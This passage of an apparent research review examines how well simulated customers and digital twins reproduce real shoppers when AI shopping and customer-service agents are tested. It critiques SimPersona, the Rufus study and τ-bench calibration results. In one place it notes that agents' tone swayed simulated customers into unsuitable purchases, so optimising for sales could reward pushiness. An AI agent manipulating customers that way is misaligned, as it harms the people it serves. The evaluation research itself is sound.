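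Mansour and colleagues argue that a developer who wants to simulate an A/B test needs the group to behave like real customers, even if the individual copies are poor. They measure this with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

*D* = Σₓ *P*(*x*) log(*P*(*x*)/*Q*(*x*)),

where *P*(*x*) is the share of people who do *x* and *Q*(*x*) is the share of simulated shoppers who do it. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. As an illustration, they had two programs predict 1,000 rolls of a five-sided die. One always answered 3, and the other answered at random. Both were right about 20% of the time, but the divergence was 10.04 for the first and 0.0095 for the second.

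Personas brought the simulated group closer to real customers on every measure, as the divergences below show (lower is better).

| Behaviour | Without personas | With personas |
|---|---|---|
| Wording of searches | 18.81 | 17.51 |
| Position of the chosen product in search results | 2.40 | 1.08 |
| Searches per session | 11.69 | 3.71 |
| Clicks per session | 11.70 | 3.72 |
| Purchases per session | 11.68 | 3.68 |

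The simulated shoppers also became more varied. The ratio of distinct to total search entries rose from 0.013 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for people. For products viewed, the ratio rose from 0.035 to 0.66, compared with 0.97 for people.

The improvement in the session counts is hard to interpret. The divergence is infinite if simulated shoppers never do something that people do, so a finite score then depends on the small number that a program substitutes for zero. The three session scores, for searches, clicks and purchases, are almost identical, although these behaviours are very different. Empty categories may therefore account for most of the scores.

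It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the content of the personas. Without a persona, little makes one of the model's sessions differ from the next, so adding almost any varied text might have made its behaviour more varied. Invented personas that have nothing to do with the shop's customers would be a better comparison than shuffled ones, because shuffling leaves the group with the same set of personas.

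In the individual test, which is more informative on this point, the model had to pick which of four products a customer had bought. It was right 25.46% of the time without a persona, which is about chance, and 47.26% with the full persona. With the shopping history alone it was right 41.11% of the time, so the written description added about six points. However, the researchers chose wrong answers that did not overlap with the customer's interests, so the test shows that the model can tell a hiker from a gardener, but not that it can predict which boots the hiker would buy.

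### How *SimPersona* learns types of buyer

*SimPersona*, developed at Shopify, learns a fixed set of buyer types from click records and measures how common each type is in every shop. *PAARS* doesn't estimate how many buyers of each type a shop has.

The method starts from the 403 numbers that summarise a buyer's behaviour in one shop. The product part comes from *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent meaning, so similar products have similar lists. The program separately averages the embeddings of the products the buyer viewed, put in the cart and bought, then compresses each average to 128 numbers. The summary covers both how someone shops and what they shop for, in the same format for every buyer.

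A neural network, called a *vector-quantised variational autoencoder*, then sorts the buyers into 256 types. It shortens the 403 numbers to a list *z* of 96 and assigns the buyer to the type whose own list *eₖ* is nearest:

*k*\* = argminₖ ‖*z* − *eₖ*‖².

A second part of the network is trained to rebuild the original summary from the type alone. Penalising its errors pushes the 256 types to preserve as much information as possible.

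Two people who look at the same skirts have similar summaries even if only one of them ever buys, so training *SimPersona* involves more than rebuilding those summaries. It also involves placing buyers closer together if they got equally far towards a purchase, liked similar products and browsed in similar ways, and predicting from each type whether its buyers are low, medium or high in engagement, exploration and purchasing. An ordinary clustering method put 66.7% of buyers in groups that mixed low and high engagement, compared with 0.5% for *SimPersona*. Part of that advantage is due to *SimPersona* being the only one trained on those labels.

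At this point the types are only numbers from 0 to 255, which have no meaning to a language model. Foumani and colleagues added 256 new tokens to Qwen3-14B's vocabulary, one for each type. A single token replaces the written persona, and the model has to learn the token's meaning during training.

They first froze the rest of the model and trained only the new tokens, using neutral goals that don't reveal whether the shopper intends to buy. If shoppers of one type usually buy, training can reduce the model's errors by making that type's token represent buying.

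They then trained the whole model with goals such as "You are here to buy skirts" or "You are here to browse skirts". This stage is meant to combine a shopper's general habits with the reason for a particular visit, because a frequent buyer sometimes only wants to look around.

The model learned from re-enactments of real shopping sessions. GPT-5 turned about 3,600 sessions from 39 shops into written instructions, and Gemini 3 Flash carried these out on the live websites. GPT-5 then discarded the unsuccessful attempts. The training examples therefore record Gemini's clicks, and they probably omit some of the hesitation and wandering in the original sessions.

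Training in two stages made the simulator more dependable. The average failure rate was about the same as with one-stage training (16.5% against 17.2%), but no shop's rate exceeded 28.5%, whereas one shop's rate reached 71.3% with one-stage training. The main reason for hiding intent was to keep the model from ignoring the tokens, but this comparison doesn't show whether the model trained in one stage ignored them.

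### Measuring conversion on 42 new shops

Foumani and colleagues tested the simulator on 42 shops they had kept out of training. Their headline figure of 8.37 million is the number of real buyers in those shops. They simulated only 50,400 sessions.

They divided buyers into purchasers, checkout abandoners, cart builders (who fill a cart but don't check out) and window shoppers. For each type in each shop, they compared the real and simulated rates of adding to the cart and of reaching checkout, which they call purchasing. The *conversion-alignment score* for either action is

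1 − |real rate − simulated rate|,

and the overall score is the average of the two. Suppose 40% of real buyers of one type add something to the cart and 15% check out, while the figures for simulated shoppers are 55% and 10%. The scores are 0.85 and 0.95, and the overall score is 0.90.

The researchers also compared each type's simulated shoppers with real buyers of other types to see whether the type mattered. The table gives the score against buyers of the same type first, then the average over all other types.

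| Real buyers | Adding to cart | Purchasing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasers | 0.706 / 0.496 | 0.742 / 0.516 | 0.724 / 0.506 |
| Checkout abandoners | 0.736 / 0.465 | 0.760 / 0.598 | 0.748 / 0.532 |
| Cart builders | 0.767 / 0.438 | 0.674 / 0.755 | 0.721 / 0.597 |
| Window shoppers | 0.942 / 0.653 | 0.965 / 0.792 | 0.954 / 0.723 |
| Average of the four | 0.788 / 0.513 | 0.785 / 0.665 | 0.787 / 0.589 |

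With one randomly chosen wrong type instead of the average over all the wrong types, the overall score was 0.576. The right type clearly matches better overall. A score of 0.787 means that the simulated rates were off by about 21 percentage points on average, not that the simulator gets 79% of buyers right.

When both rates are near zero, the score is high even if the simulator misses every sale. For example, if 2% of real shoppers buy something and no simulated ones do, the simulator scores 0.98. This makes window shoppers the easiest group to score well on, and excluding them lowers the average from 0.787 to 0.731.

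A simulator can score well on window shoppers and still get a shop's overall add-to-cart rate badly wrong, because window shoppers are by far the largest group in many shops. Suppose they make up 90% of visitors and never add anything to the cart, while the other 10% do so half the time. The shop's true rate is then 5%. A score of 0.942 for window shoppers would mean that 5.8% of the simulated ones add something to the cart. Even if the simulator got everyone else right, it would put the shop's rate at about 10%, twice the real figure.

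The simulation fails most clearly for cart builders, who by definition hardly ever check out. Simulated cart builders matched the purchase rates of other types (0.755) better than those of real cart builders (0.674). The lower score implies that about a third of the simulated cart builders checked out. Foumani and colleagues write that simulated shoppers match their own type better than other types by 21 to 24 points in every group, but their figures for cart builders give an overall gap of about 12. This group matters to a shop that wants to test reminders or discounts for abandoned carts, because the simulated shoppers would often have bought anyway.

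### How much the tokens change behaviour

The comparison with wrong types is weaker than a persona-shuffle test because the researchers compared the same simulated sessions with different real buyers, rather than giving simulated shoppers the wrong token. Window shoppers' goals also included the word "browse", while the other groups' goals included "buy". That difference in wording could explain part of the gap between right and wrong types.

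There is better evidence that the tokens matter. The researchers grouped the types by how much their buyers purchase, and compared the groups using *Cohen's d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within the groups. Between low- and high-purchase types, *d* was 2.80, and values above 0.8 usually count as large. Simulated shoppers of low-purchase types almost never put anything in the cart, while medium types did so in 29.4% of sessions and high types in 72.0%.

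Foumani and colleagues say that all three groups had a goal to buy. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of the set-up, because the low group consists of buyers who never used the cart, and window shoppers normally had a goal to browse. This problem doesn't affect the difference between medium and high types, which is large.

A large *d* shows that the types behave differently from one another, but not that the differences are as large or small as those among real shoppers. In the training data, real buyers in the medium group had a checkout rate of zero, while simulated shoppers of medium types reached checkout in 13.7% of sessions. This mismatch is consistent with the trouble with cart builders.

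The types differed less in engagement (*d* = 0.76) and hardly at all in exploration (0.10), which covers searching and looking at products and collections. One reason is that every goal named a product category, so even the least curious shopper had to search or open a product. Real buyers also differed little on this measure; the high group had only 0.12 more events per session than the medium group. A shop could not use these simulated shoppers to test whether a new menu helps people who like to look around.

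The researchers also removed the tokens and gave every simulated shopper a neutral goal. With tokens, the shoppers added items to the cart 18% more often. But 15.6% of sessions without tokens crashed, compared with 5.3% of those with tokens, and per session that didn't crash, the increase was only about 5%. Bigger effects in opposite directions could partly cancel out in the total, since a window shopper's token ought to reduce purchases.

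### Did the simulation get the mix right?

Foumani and colleagues tested separately whether the 256 types capture each shop's mix of buyers. They calculated what share of each type's buyers fell into each of the four groups, such as purchasers and window shoppers, then predicted each shop's mix of groups from the number of buyers of each type it had. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the predicted and real mixes was 0.054, where 0 means the mixes are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The predictions also explained 95% of the variation in add-to-cart rates between shops.

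These are good results for sorting real buyers, but the test used no simulated shoppers. The researchers sorted buyers by their past behaviour and then recovered that behaviour from the types. They call this a stringent test because the network never saw the four group labels, but it did train on how far each buyer got towards a purchase, which is very similar information. The profiles of the types also came from all the buyers, including those in the shop whose mix the researchers were predicting, and the largest shop supplied over a third of the buyers.

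A more direct test would be to run the right mix of simulated shoppers in each shop and compare their overall rates with those of real shoppers. Foumani and colleagues do not report that comparison.

The conversion scores have a related problem. A buyer's type depends partly on how often they add to the cart and check out, and the researchers don't say whether the history that determined the type came before the behaviour they scored. The scores may therefore show only that the model has learned what each token stands for, not that it can predict what buyers will do later. By contrast, *SimGym* builds personas from records that don't overlap with the sessions used for scoring, and Zhao and colleagues group shoppers only by what they did before the session in question.

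It would also help to know how high the score could go, which can be estimated by comparing real users with each other. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for users of AI assistants who had similar goals. In conversations about coding, the divergence between two sets of real users was 0.028, while the divergence between real users and the best of 24 simulators was 0.246.

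*SimPersona* has no such reference point, and chance alone could lower its score considerably. If the 50,400 sessions were spread evenly, there would be fewer than five for each type in each shop. With five sessions, even a simulator with exactly the right cart rate of 40% would score only about 0.83 on average. Some of the 21-point error may be due to chance, and scoring small samples of real buyers against the rest would give an estimate of how much.

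### Types are coarser than people

Even a simulator with a perfect score for a type may not reproduce how the people in it differ. A simulator that gives them all the type's average habits, like the mixing simulator described earlier, can match their purchase rate exactly.

Errors also cancel in averages, so a simulator can reproduce average behaviour even if none of its simulated people behave realistically. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) compared simulated office workers with real ones on 13 measures, such as how they divided their time. On every measure, the simulation looked more accurate when the researchers averaged everyone's behaviour before comparing it.

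A simulator can also be close to right on average while misrepresenting the difference between groups of customers. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used sales conversations from a Chinese matchmaking service, where some of the customers later paid. One model read part of each conversation and wrote the customer's next message, and another rated how close the customer seemed to buying, from 0 to 4. The ratings for simulated messages were 0.09 points too high for customers who later paid and 0.40 too high for those who didn't. When Chen told the simulator that it could lose interest, the average error fell to a fifth of its size, but the gap between the two groups' errors barely changed, and the simulator was now too reluctant when it played the customers who later paid.

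Some of that difference is unavoidable because the model didn't know who would later pay, while a real customer's next message often gives a clue. Even an ideal simulator would make future buyers look a little too reluctant and everyone else a little too keen. Missing information can't explain why the original simulator made both groups look too keen.

Learned descriptions can capture differences between individual users. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to describe each user in ordinary language. During training, a second model plays the user described, then compares its conversation with the real one and points out differences in the user's behaviour. The original version of the small model uses this feedback to revise the description. The finished descriptions separate what a user wants from how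 they behave, so a developer can give the same user a new task. Mehri and colleagues report that these descriptions preserve more of the variety among real users and make individuals easier to tell apart. They studied conversations between people and AI assistants, where all of a user's behaviour is in the messages. A shopper's description would also have to predict what that person clicks on and when they leave without buying.

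## Do simulated customers use and rate a shopping assistant as real customers do?

The most direct evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who had 40 people shop with Amazon's Rufus and then had a digital twin of each person repeat the tasks. The twins' conversations were about as long as people's, and most of their average survey ratings were similar. But the twins almost never chose the same product as the person they were modelled on, and they rarely complained. The published results mostly compare people and twins as groups, so they are little evidence of whether any twin resembled its own person.

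### How the Rufus study worked

The researchers recruited 50 people in the United States through Prolific, a company that supplies research participants, and analysed data from the 40 who finished. A 15-minute survey covered demographics, shopping habits, personality and confidence in choosing each type of product. Participants also wrote three sentences about themselves and three about their daily routine.

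Each person did two tasks. One group looked for a $400 monitor with the highest possible resolution and an outfit for a summer wedding with a green theme. The other looked for an ergonomic $800 chair and a waterproof hiking jacket. The outfit and the jacket each had a budget of $200. (The paper's table of tasks mislabels some descriptions, but the text makes the pairs clear.) The tasks were hypothetical, so adding a product to the cart counted as buying it.

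The twins ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet at a temperature of 0.2. Sun and colleagues built the personas from the survey answers and from each person's recorded sessions and feedback after the tasks, for example to infer how much the person relied on comparing products. The twins may therefore have had hints about the behaviour and ratings they had to reproduce, which makes any agreement less impressive.

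### Similar conversations, different products

The table shows averages per session.

| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue turns | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Recommended products opened | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Suggested questions clicked | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Words in the first message | 14.8 | 7.8 |
| Characters in all messages | 120 | 218 |

The difference in the number of dialogue turns was not statistically significant, but the conversations were too short to differ much in length. People's and twins' first messages had an average similarity in meaning of 0.49, where 1 means identical. The task sets the product and the budget, so two strangers doing the same task would also write similar first messages.

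To compare whole sessions, the researchers turned each one into a sequence of actions, such as asking a question, clicking on a product and adding it to the cart. They measured the *Levenshtein distance* between sequences, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. Suppose a person asks Rufus a question, opens a product, reads a review and adds the product to the cart. The twin asks a question, clicks on a suggested question, asks a follow-up, opens a product and adds it to the cart. Three edits turn one sequence into the other. Dividing three by the five actions in the longer sequence gives a normalized distance of 0.6 and a similarity of 0.4.

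The average similarity in the study was 0.11. This is low, but there is no human baseline to compare it with. Two people buying the same monitor might also take very different paths, and so might one person on two different days.

The purchase decisions are even less informative. Every person bought something, so always predicting a purchase would give a perfect F1 score of 1. Sun and colleagues report a lower score for the twins, 0.9, yet treat it as a sign of alignment.

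The paper is also inconsistent about how often the twins added a product to the cart, giving 76 of 80 sessions in one passage and every session in another. These figures would give F1 scores of 0.97 and 1, so neither explains the reported 0.9. That score may cover only the 40 outfit and jacket sessions, where the instructions made buying optional. If the four sessions in which the twins added nothing were all in this group, the twins would have agreed with people in exactly 90% of it, though the F1 would still be 0.95.

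A twin and its person chose the same product in 1.3% of cases, or one pair in 80, which the introduction rounds up to about 2%. Exact matching is a harsh test on a site as large as Amazon. For example, one participant chose an LG 4K monitor and the twin chose an MSI one, which might suit the same buyer equally well. Comparing price, brand and features would have been more useful.

Among the twins, 45% of selections were duplicates, compared with 23% among people. The twins looked at more products than people did, but their choices were less varied. This fits average-user behaviour, but the personas may not be the only cause. The twins opened with short, uniform requests, so Rufus may have shown them similar lists. The low temperature would also have made their choices from those lists more alike.

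### Did each twin match its own person?

A twin that captures an individual should resemble that person more than it resembles other people doing the same task. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the similarity between twin *i* and person *j*, the quantity to calculate is the average over all twins of

*s*(*i*, *i*) − mean of *s*(*i*, *j*) over everyone else who did the task.

Sun and colleagues don't report this comparison for products, messages, paths or ratings. The Rufus logs already contain the data for it, since about 20 people did each task. Foumani and colleagues made a similar check for types of buyer by comparing matched pairs with mismatched ones.

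The duplicate counts give a rough estimate of how often two people chose the same product. With 20 people per task, there are 190 possible pairs for each task and 760 across all tasks. If 23% of people's 80 selections were duplicates, about 18 selections matched another person's. That means at least nine pairs of people agreed, or 1.2% of all pairs, and more if three or more people picked the same product. A person's twin therefore matched their choice about as often as another participant picked at random would have, or less often.

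The same calculation for the twins gives at least 18 matching pairs, or 2.4%. Two twins of different people agreed more often than a twin and its own person did. One match in 80 is too few for a firm conclusion, because the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 7%. But the product choices provide no evidence that the personas made the twins individual.

### How the twins rated Rufus

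After the tasks, people and twins answered the same survey on a scale from 1 to 5. Their ratings did not differ significantly on whether Rufus's answers matched the question, or on coherence, enjoyment, helpfulness and trust. This doesn't prove that the ratings were the same, because the study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point if these ratings varied about as much as the satisfaction ratings did.

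The researchers compared the survey responses using Welch's *t*-test, which compares the averages of two groups and ignores which simulated customer is paired with which real one. The comparison therefore doesn't measure how closely each simulated customer matches their real counterpart.

Two questions showed significant differences. People were more satisfied with the product they had picked, at 4.5 against 3.97 for the twins. The paper's conclusion that the twins overestimate satisfaction contradicts these figures. The twins' ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.59 against 0.91 for people, which is consistent with the reduced variety that researchers have found in simulated survey answers.

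The other significant difference was in whether shoppers preferred Rufus to ordinary search, but the paper is inconsistent about which group preferred it more. According to the introduction and a section heading, it was the twins, but according to the text under that heading, it was the people. Neither the text nor the tables give the average ratings for this question, which would show which version is correct. The inconsistency matters because a shop probably most wants to know whether customers prefer the assistant to the search box.

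Each twin rated its own session and the product it chose, so a low satisfaction score could mean that the twin judged harshly or that it chose badly. Researchers could separate these explanations by showing each twin the actual session of the customer it simulates and asking it to predict that customer's rating.

### What people complained about

People's written comments were more varied than the twins'. One person compared Rufus to a personal shopper. Another was frustrated that Rufus "got my gender wrong" and showed men's clothing. A third had the opposite problem when looking for a wedding outfit. Others disliked seeing fewer options at a time than in an ordinary search, and some worried about manipulation. The twins mostly praised Rufus for being efficient and well organised, and rarely mentioned a problem.

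*What 40 real shoppers and their AI doubles revealed* (Bhatia, 2026) reports that Dakuo Wang, the study's corresponding author, thinks current twins differ from real shoppers because they follow instructions to the end without curiosity or irritation. People misclicked and looked at products outside their budget, but the twins never did. Some of this comes from the software and not the model, since a twin in *UXAgent* chooses a button by name and so can't misclick.

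It is also hard to tell why the twins didn't mention gender. Each twin had its own conversation with Rufus, which can answer the same question differently each time, so Rufus may never have made that mistake with them. To test whether a simulated customer notices a fault, researchers have to make sure the fault occurs in its conversation.

Sun and colleagues conclude that twins can provide early, "directional" signals but can't replace people. They recommend using twins for quick feedback and pilot tests, and real participants for questions of satisfaction, trust and fairness. In an interview published by Prolific, Bhatia says a study with twins takes three to five days, compared with two to three months for a conventional one. Prolific sells access to human participants, so it has a commercial interest in the advice to keep using them, but the advice is sensible given the evidence.

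However, the study doesn't fully support even the first half of this advice. A developer should be able to use a directional signal to judge whether a new version is better or worse, but the study didn't compare versions of Rufus.

### Testing with a deliberately bad assistant

In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues (2026) compared two assistants by paying 897 people to shop for clothes and shoes, which produced 4,146 conversations. A helpful assistant handled about 80% of the tasks, and one designed to be bad handled the rest. The bad assistant subtly misread keywords, dwelt on trivia and searched the catalogue with incomplete product information. After each task, participants reviewed the conversation and rated how they had felt at each turn.

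With the bad assistant, people's satisfaction score fell from 0.38 to 0.23 and their frustration score rose from 0.06 to 0.16. They also accepted 10.8% fewer recommendations, but that difference was not statistically significant. A shop that looked only at purchases could miss a fault that clearly annoyed its customers. This is another reason not to rely heavily on the buying decisions in the Rufus study.

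The researchers then tested three simulators built on Google's Gemini models. One had only a prompt, with an instruction that its mood should worsen if it made no progress. Another also received the three most similar human conversations at each turn. The third was fine-tuned on the human conversations. In the key test, the researchers gave the second and third simulators only human conversations with the good assistant, then had them talk to the bad one.

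Two of the simulators reacted to the worse assistant much as people had. They showed more frustration, asked for more clarification and accepted fewer recommendations. A third simulator, which had only a prompt, matched people's reactions less closely. This is the best evidence here that simulated shoppers can detect a worse assistant, but the two assistants were deliberately made very different, and developers usually want to compare versions that both work fairly well. The simulators also had no individual personas, so the result concerns shoppers as a group.

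A simulated shopper's frustration is harder to measure. Meshi and colleagues had a language model read the conversations and estimate the customer's feelings. For real customers, they could compare these estimates with the customers' own ratings using *Kendall's τ*, which is 1 when two sets of ratings are in the same order and 0 when they are unrelated.

| | Satisfaction | Frustration |
|---|---|---|
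| Model and the customer | 0.165 | 0.168 |
| Human observer and the customer | 0.155 | 0.12 |
| Model and human observer | 0.579 | 0.485 |

Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.165 means that the model put about 58% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Human observers did no better, so the problem probably lies in the transcripts, which contain little of what customers feel. The model identified the better assistant overall but exaggerated the gap between the two. A developer could use such ratings to choose between two very different assistants, but they don't reliably show how particular customers feel or how large an improvement is.

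A developer who checks simulated ratings against the opinions of staff who read the transcripts may also be falsely reassured, because the two can agree well and both be wrong about the customer.

### Evidence from newer models

No later study seems to have repeated the paired design with a shopping assistant. For their toolkit *VISTA* (2026), researchers at Columbia University and the company Arklex.ai used part of *UXAgent* to run simulated customers, some of them on GPT-5.4, against a shopping agent on Shopify. But their comparison with real customers covered only an education agent. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) paired customers with digital twins and tested the twins on answers that were not used to build them. Twins based on interviews predicted reactions to a building-products company's advertising better than twins based on demographics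 alone, but watching a commercial is much simpler than talking to an assistant.

*CustomerSim* (Pruksachatkun, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as customers of a shopping agent that ran on GPT-5.2. Each of the 360 personas had requirements and dealbreakers. A decision was correct if the simulated customer bought a recommended product that met the requirements and had no dealbreakers, or left when the agent had recommended nothing suitable. GPT-5.6 decided correctly in 73.1% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.8 in 72.3%.

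Many of the errors came from leniency, with simulated customers accepting products that broke their own stated rules. The agent's tone could also sway them to buy an unsuitable product or reject a suitable one. Real customers compromise too, so a perfect score might be stricter than human behaviour, but Pruksachatkun and colleagues had no matched group of people to show how often this happens. Still, a developer who scored agents by their sales to these simulated customers could end up rewarding pushiness.

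Making a simulated customer sound more human doesn't necessarily make its decisions more accurate. When the researchers told the small model Gemma 3 to write more like a person, its wording became more natural, but the share of its decisions that were correct fell from 41.7% to 24.9%. The same instruction barely changed the decisions of another small model, Qwen3. A developer who judged realism by reading transcripts might well have chosen the less accurate version of Gemma.

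Politeness is a problem outside shopping as well. Iglesias, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, built twins of customers at a British bank from records that included their past conversations. The twins' replies were close in meaning to the customers' real ones, which is unsurprising given that source. A language model rated both for personality, and the twins came within half a point of the customers on a five-point scale for every trait except neuroticism, where they scored lower. Telling a twin to be angry made it angrier, but then the developer has to decide how many customers are angry and when. Zhou and colleagues also found that simulated users gave customer-service agents more positive feedback than people did.

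Simulated participants do complain in some settings. In *InterviewPlayground* (2026), AI interviewers questioned people and simulated participants. In the lowest-rated conversations from each group, repetitive questions were the most common problem, and both groups expressed frustration in similar ways. This shows that simulated complaints can be realistic, but not that they are as frequent as real ones, because the researchers selected the worst conversations.

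Simulated and real participants differed more when the questions were sensitive. Simulated participants tended to tell the interviewer they were uncomfortable, while real participants more often didn't mention it until the survey afterwards. A shopping assistant trained only on simulated customers might therefore rely on customers to say when they are uncomfortable, which many real customers would not do.

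## Does an agent score the same with simulated users as with people?

An agent usually scores differently with simulated users than with people. Two studies had people play the customer in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and compared an agent's success with them and with simulated users on the same tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that the agent succeeded more often with most general-purpose models as simulated users than with people. Seshadri and colleagues found that success with simulated users was sometimes higher and sometimes lower than with people, and that the gap was larger for some groups of people than for others.

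### Changing only the customer

Seshadri and colleagues first ran all 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent succeeded on 67.0% of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8% with another copy of GPT-4o, 71.3% with Kimi-K2-Thinking and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is the average of three runs with a standard deviation of at most 3.5 points, so the nine-point range is probably not just chance. A developer who tested an old agent with Sonnet 3.7 and a new one with Sonnet 4.5 could see an improvement of about nine points even if the agents were identical.

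To compare these results with people's, the researchers recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most combinations of age group and dialect or country. Each participant played the customer in four of 18 tasks. The researchers removed names and personality cues from the scripts so that participants could write as they normally would.

The researchers chose the 18 tasks to cover a range of difficulty. GPT-4o had attempted each retail task five times, with GPT-4o also playing the customer. The researchers took three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five.

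### How calibration error works

The calibration error is

Σ_b *w_b* |*h_b* − *s_b*|,

where *h_b* is the agent's success rate with people on tasks in difficulty group *b*, *s_b* is its success rate with simulated users, and *w_b* is the group's share of the conversations.

Suppose half the conversations are about easy tasks and half about hard ones. With people, the agent succeeds on 80% of the easy tasks and 30% of the hard ones. With simulated users, it succeeds on 90% and 20%. The overall success rate is 55% in both cases, so a developer who looked only at the total would see no difference between simulated users and people. The calibration error, however, is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 10 = 10 points.

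Similarly, the agent's success rate in the study was 50.0% with simulated users across the six levels and 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English, but the calibration error for these speakers was 11.7 points. For all US participants, the success rate was 45.2% and the calibration error was 15.1 points. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of US participants on tasks it had never solved with simulated users, and with only 39.0% on tasks it had solved 60% of the time with simulated users.

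Part of this pattern arises because the same five runs determined both a task's difficulty level and its simulated success rate. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 20%, it will fail all five runs 33% of the time (0.8⁵), giving the task a recorded rate of zero. The top level similarly includes tasks on which the agent was lucky. In a second set of runs with the same simulator, the agent would therefore score higher on the hardest tasks and lower on the easiest. This effect can't easily explain the gap in the 60% group, but that group has only three tasks.

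Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by sorting tasks by the agent's average success across all their simulators. They also compared separate groups of people and found a calibration error of 8.1 points between them, so a simulator with an error of 8 points matches people about as well as one group of people matches another.

### Differences between groups of people

Seshadri and colleagues compared each group with the same simulated results. The table shows the agent's success rate with people and the calibration error.

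| Participants | Success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2 | 13.0 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1 | 14.5 |
| African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0 | 18.9 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4 | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2 | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5 | 15.6 |
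| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The difference between the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It grew from 8 points among the youngest participants to 19 among the oldest, though the oldest group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

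A shop that relied on this simulator would overestimate its agent's success with speakers of African American Vernacular English by about 11 points. It also could not see the difference between the groups, because the simulator produces one set of results for everyone.

The reason for the difference is less clear, because the study compared White speakers of Standard American English with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English and so can't separate dialect from everything else that differs between the groups. The agent more often took the right action with the wrong details for the African American Vernacular English speakers (39.0% of conversations against 25.2%). Message length and politeness don't explain these errors, since both were similar across the two groups.

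Adding a typical first name and a city to the simulator's prompt, to indicate where the customer came from, lowered the calibration error by 7.9 points for Indian participants, raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed it for Nigerians. Asking the simulator to be less polite lowered the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English.

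These changes could be largely due to chance. The researchers sorted the tasks again after each new prompt, and 11 of the 18 changed level with the prompt for less politeness. But a task with a true success rate of 50% would change level about three times in four between two sets of five runs, even with the same prompt. Rerunning the original prompt would have shown how many tasks change level by chance.

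### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people in the United States to test a GPT-5.2 agent on all 165 retail and airline tasks. Three people did each task and rated the agent afterwards. Then 31 models played the same customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and up to 77.8% of those with simulated users.

To compare simulators, the researchers created the *User-Sim Index*, which is the average of six scores from 0 to 100. Four of them cover how customers write and behave. For each measure, such as the share of turns that include "please" or "thanks", the score is

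100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*),

where *M* is the simulator's average and *H* is people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of turns and people in 15.3%, which gives a score of 48. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of 7.

The table shows the six parts for DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scores for people come from comparing the three groups of participants with each other.

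| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style (length, politeness, repetition) | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information (how much, how early) | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification (questions, doubt, pushback) | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors (frustration, accusations, changes of plan) | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
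| Success rate (100 minus calibration error) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| **Index** | **92.7** | **76.0** | **60.3** |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked 28th of the 31 simulators on the index, but its calibration error was the lowest, equal to that for people. The low error may be partly luck, since it is the best of 31 results. Still, the index is a poor way to choose a simulator for estimating how often an agent will succeed, because raising the calibration error from 10 points to 20 lowers the index by only 1.7 points.

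The score for reactions to errors comes from a program that searched every customer turn for words suggesting frustration, blame or a change of plan, without checking whether the agent had just made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the score measures how often customers use such language, not how they respond to a particular failure.

### Making the simulator more human

Zhou and colleagues then used their findings to write a persona prompt instructing GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after mistakes. On 50 tasks, the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 points to 29.

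With the prompt, polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on the same tasks. But uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, about twice the human rate. Emotional turns fell from 1.3%, which matched the human rate, to 0.7%, even though the prompt included an instruction to express frustration.

The index exaggerates small changes in rare behaviour. The drop in emotional turns is only about one turn in 170, but it lowers the score for that measure from 100 to 70. A simulator that never does something people do once in a thousand turns scores zero for it. Reactions to errors, which combine only three measures, account for about 4 of the 6.3 points the index lost. The higher calibration error is a better reason to reject the prompt.

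*Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) applied the index to prompts for four kinds of difficult customer. Three lowered the retail score from the default of 72.0, but one, labelled "Fragment", raised it to 79.6, perhaps because real customers often write in short pieces.

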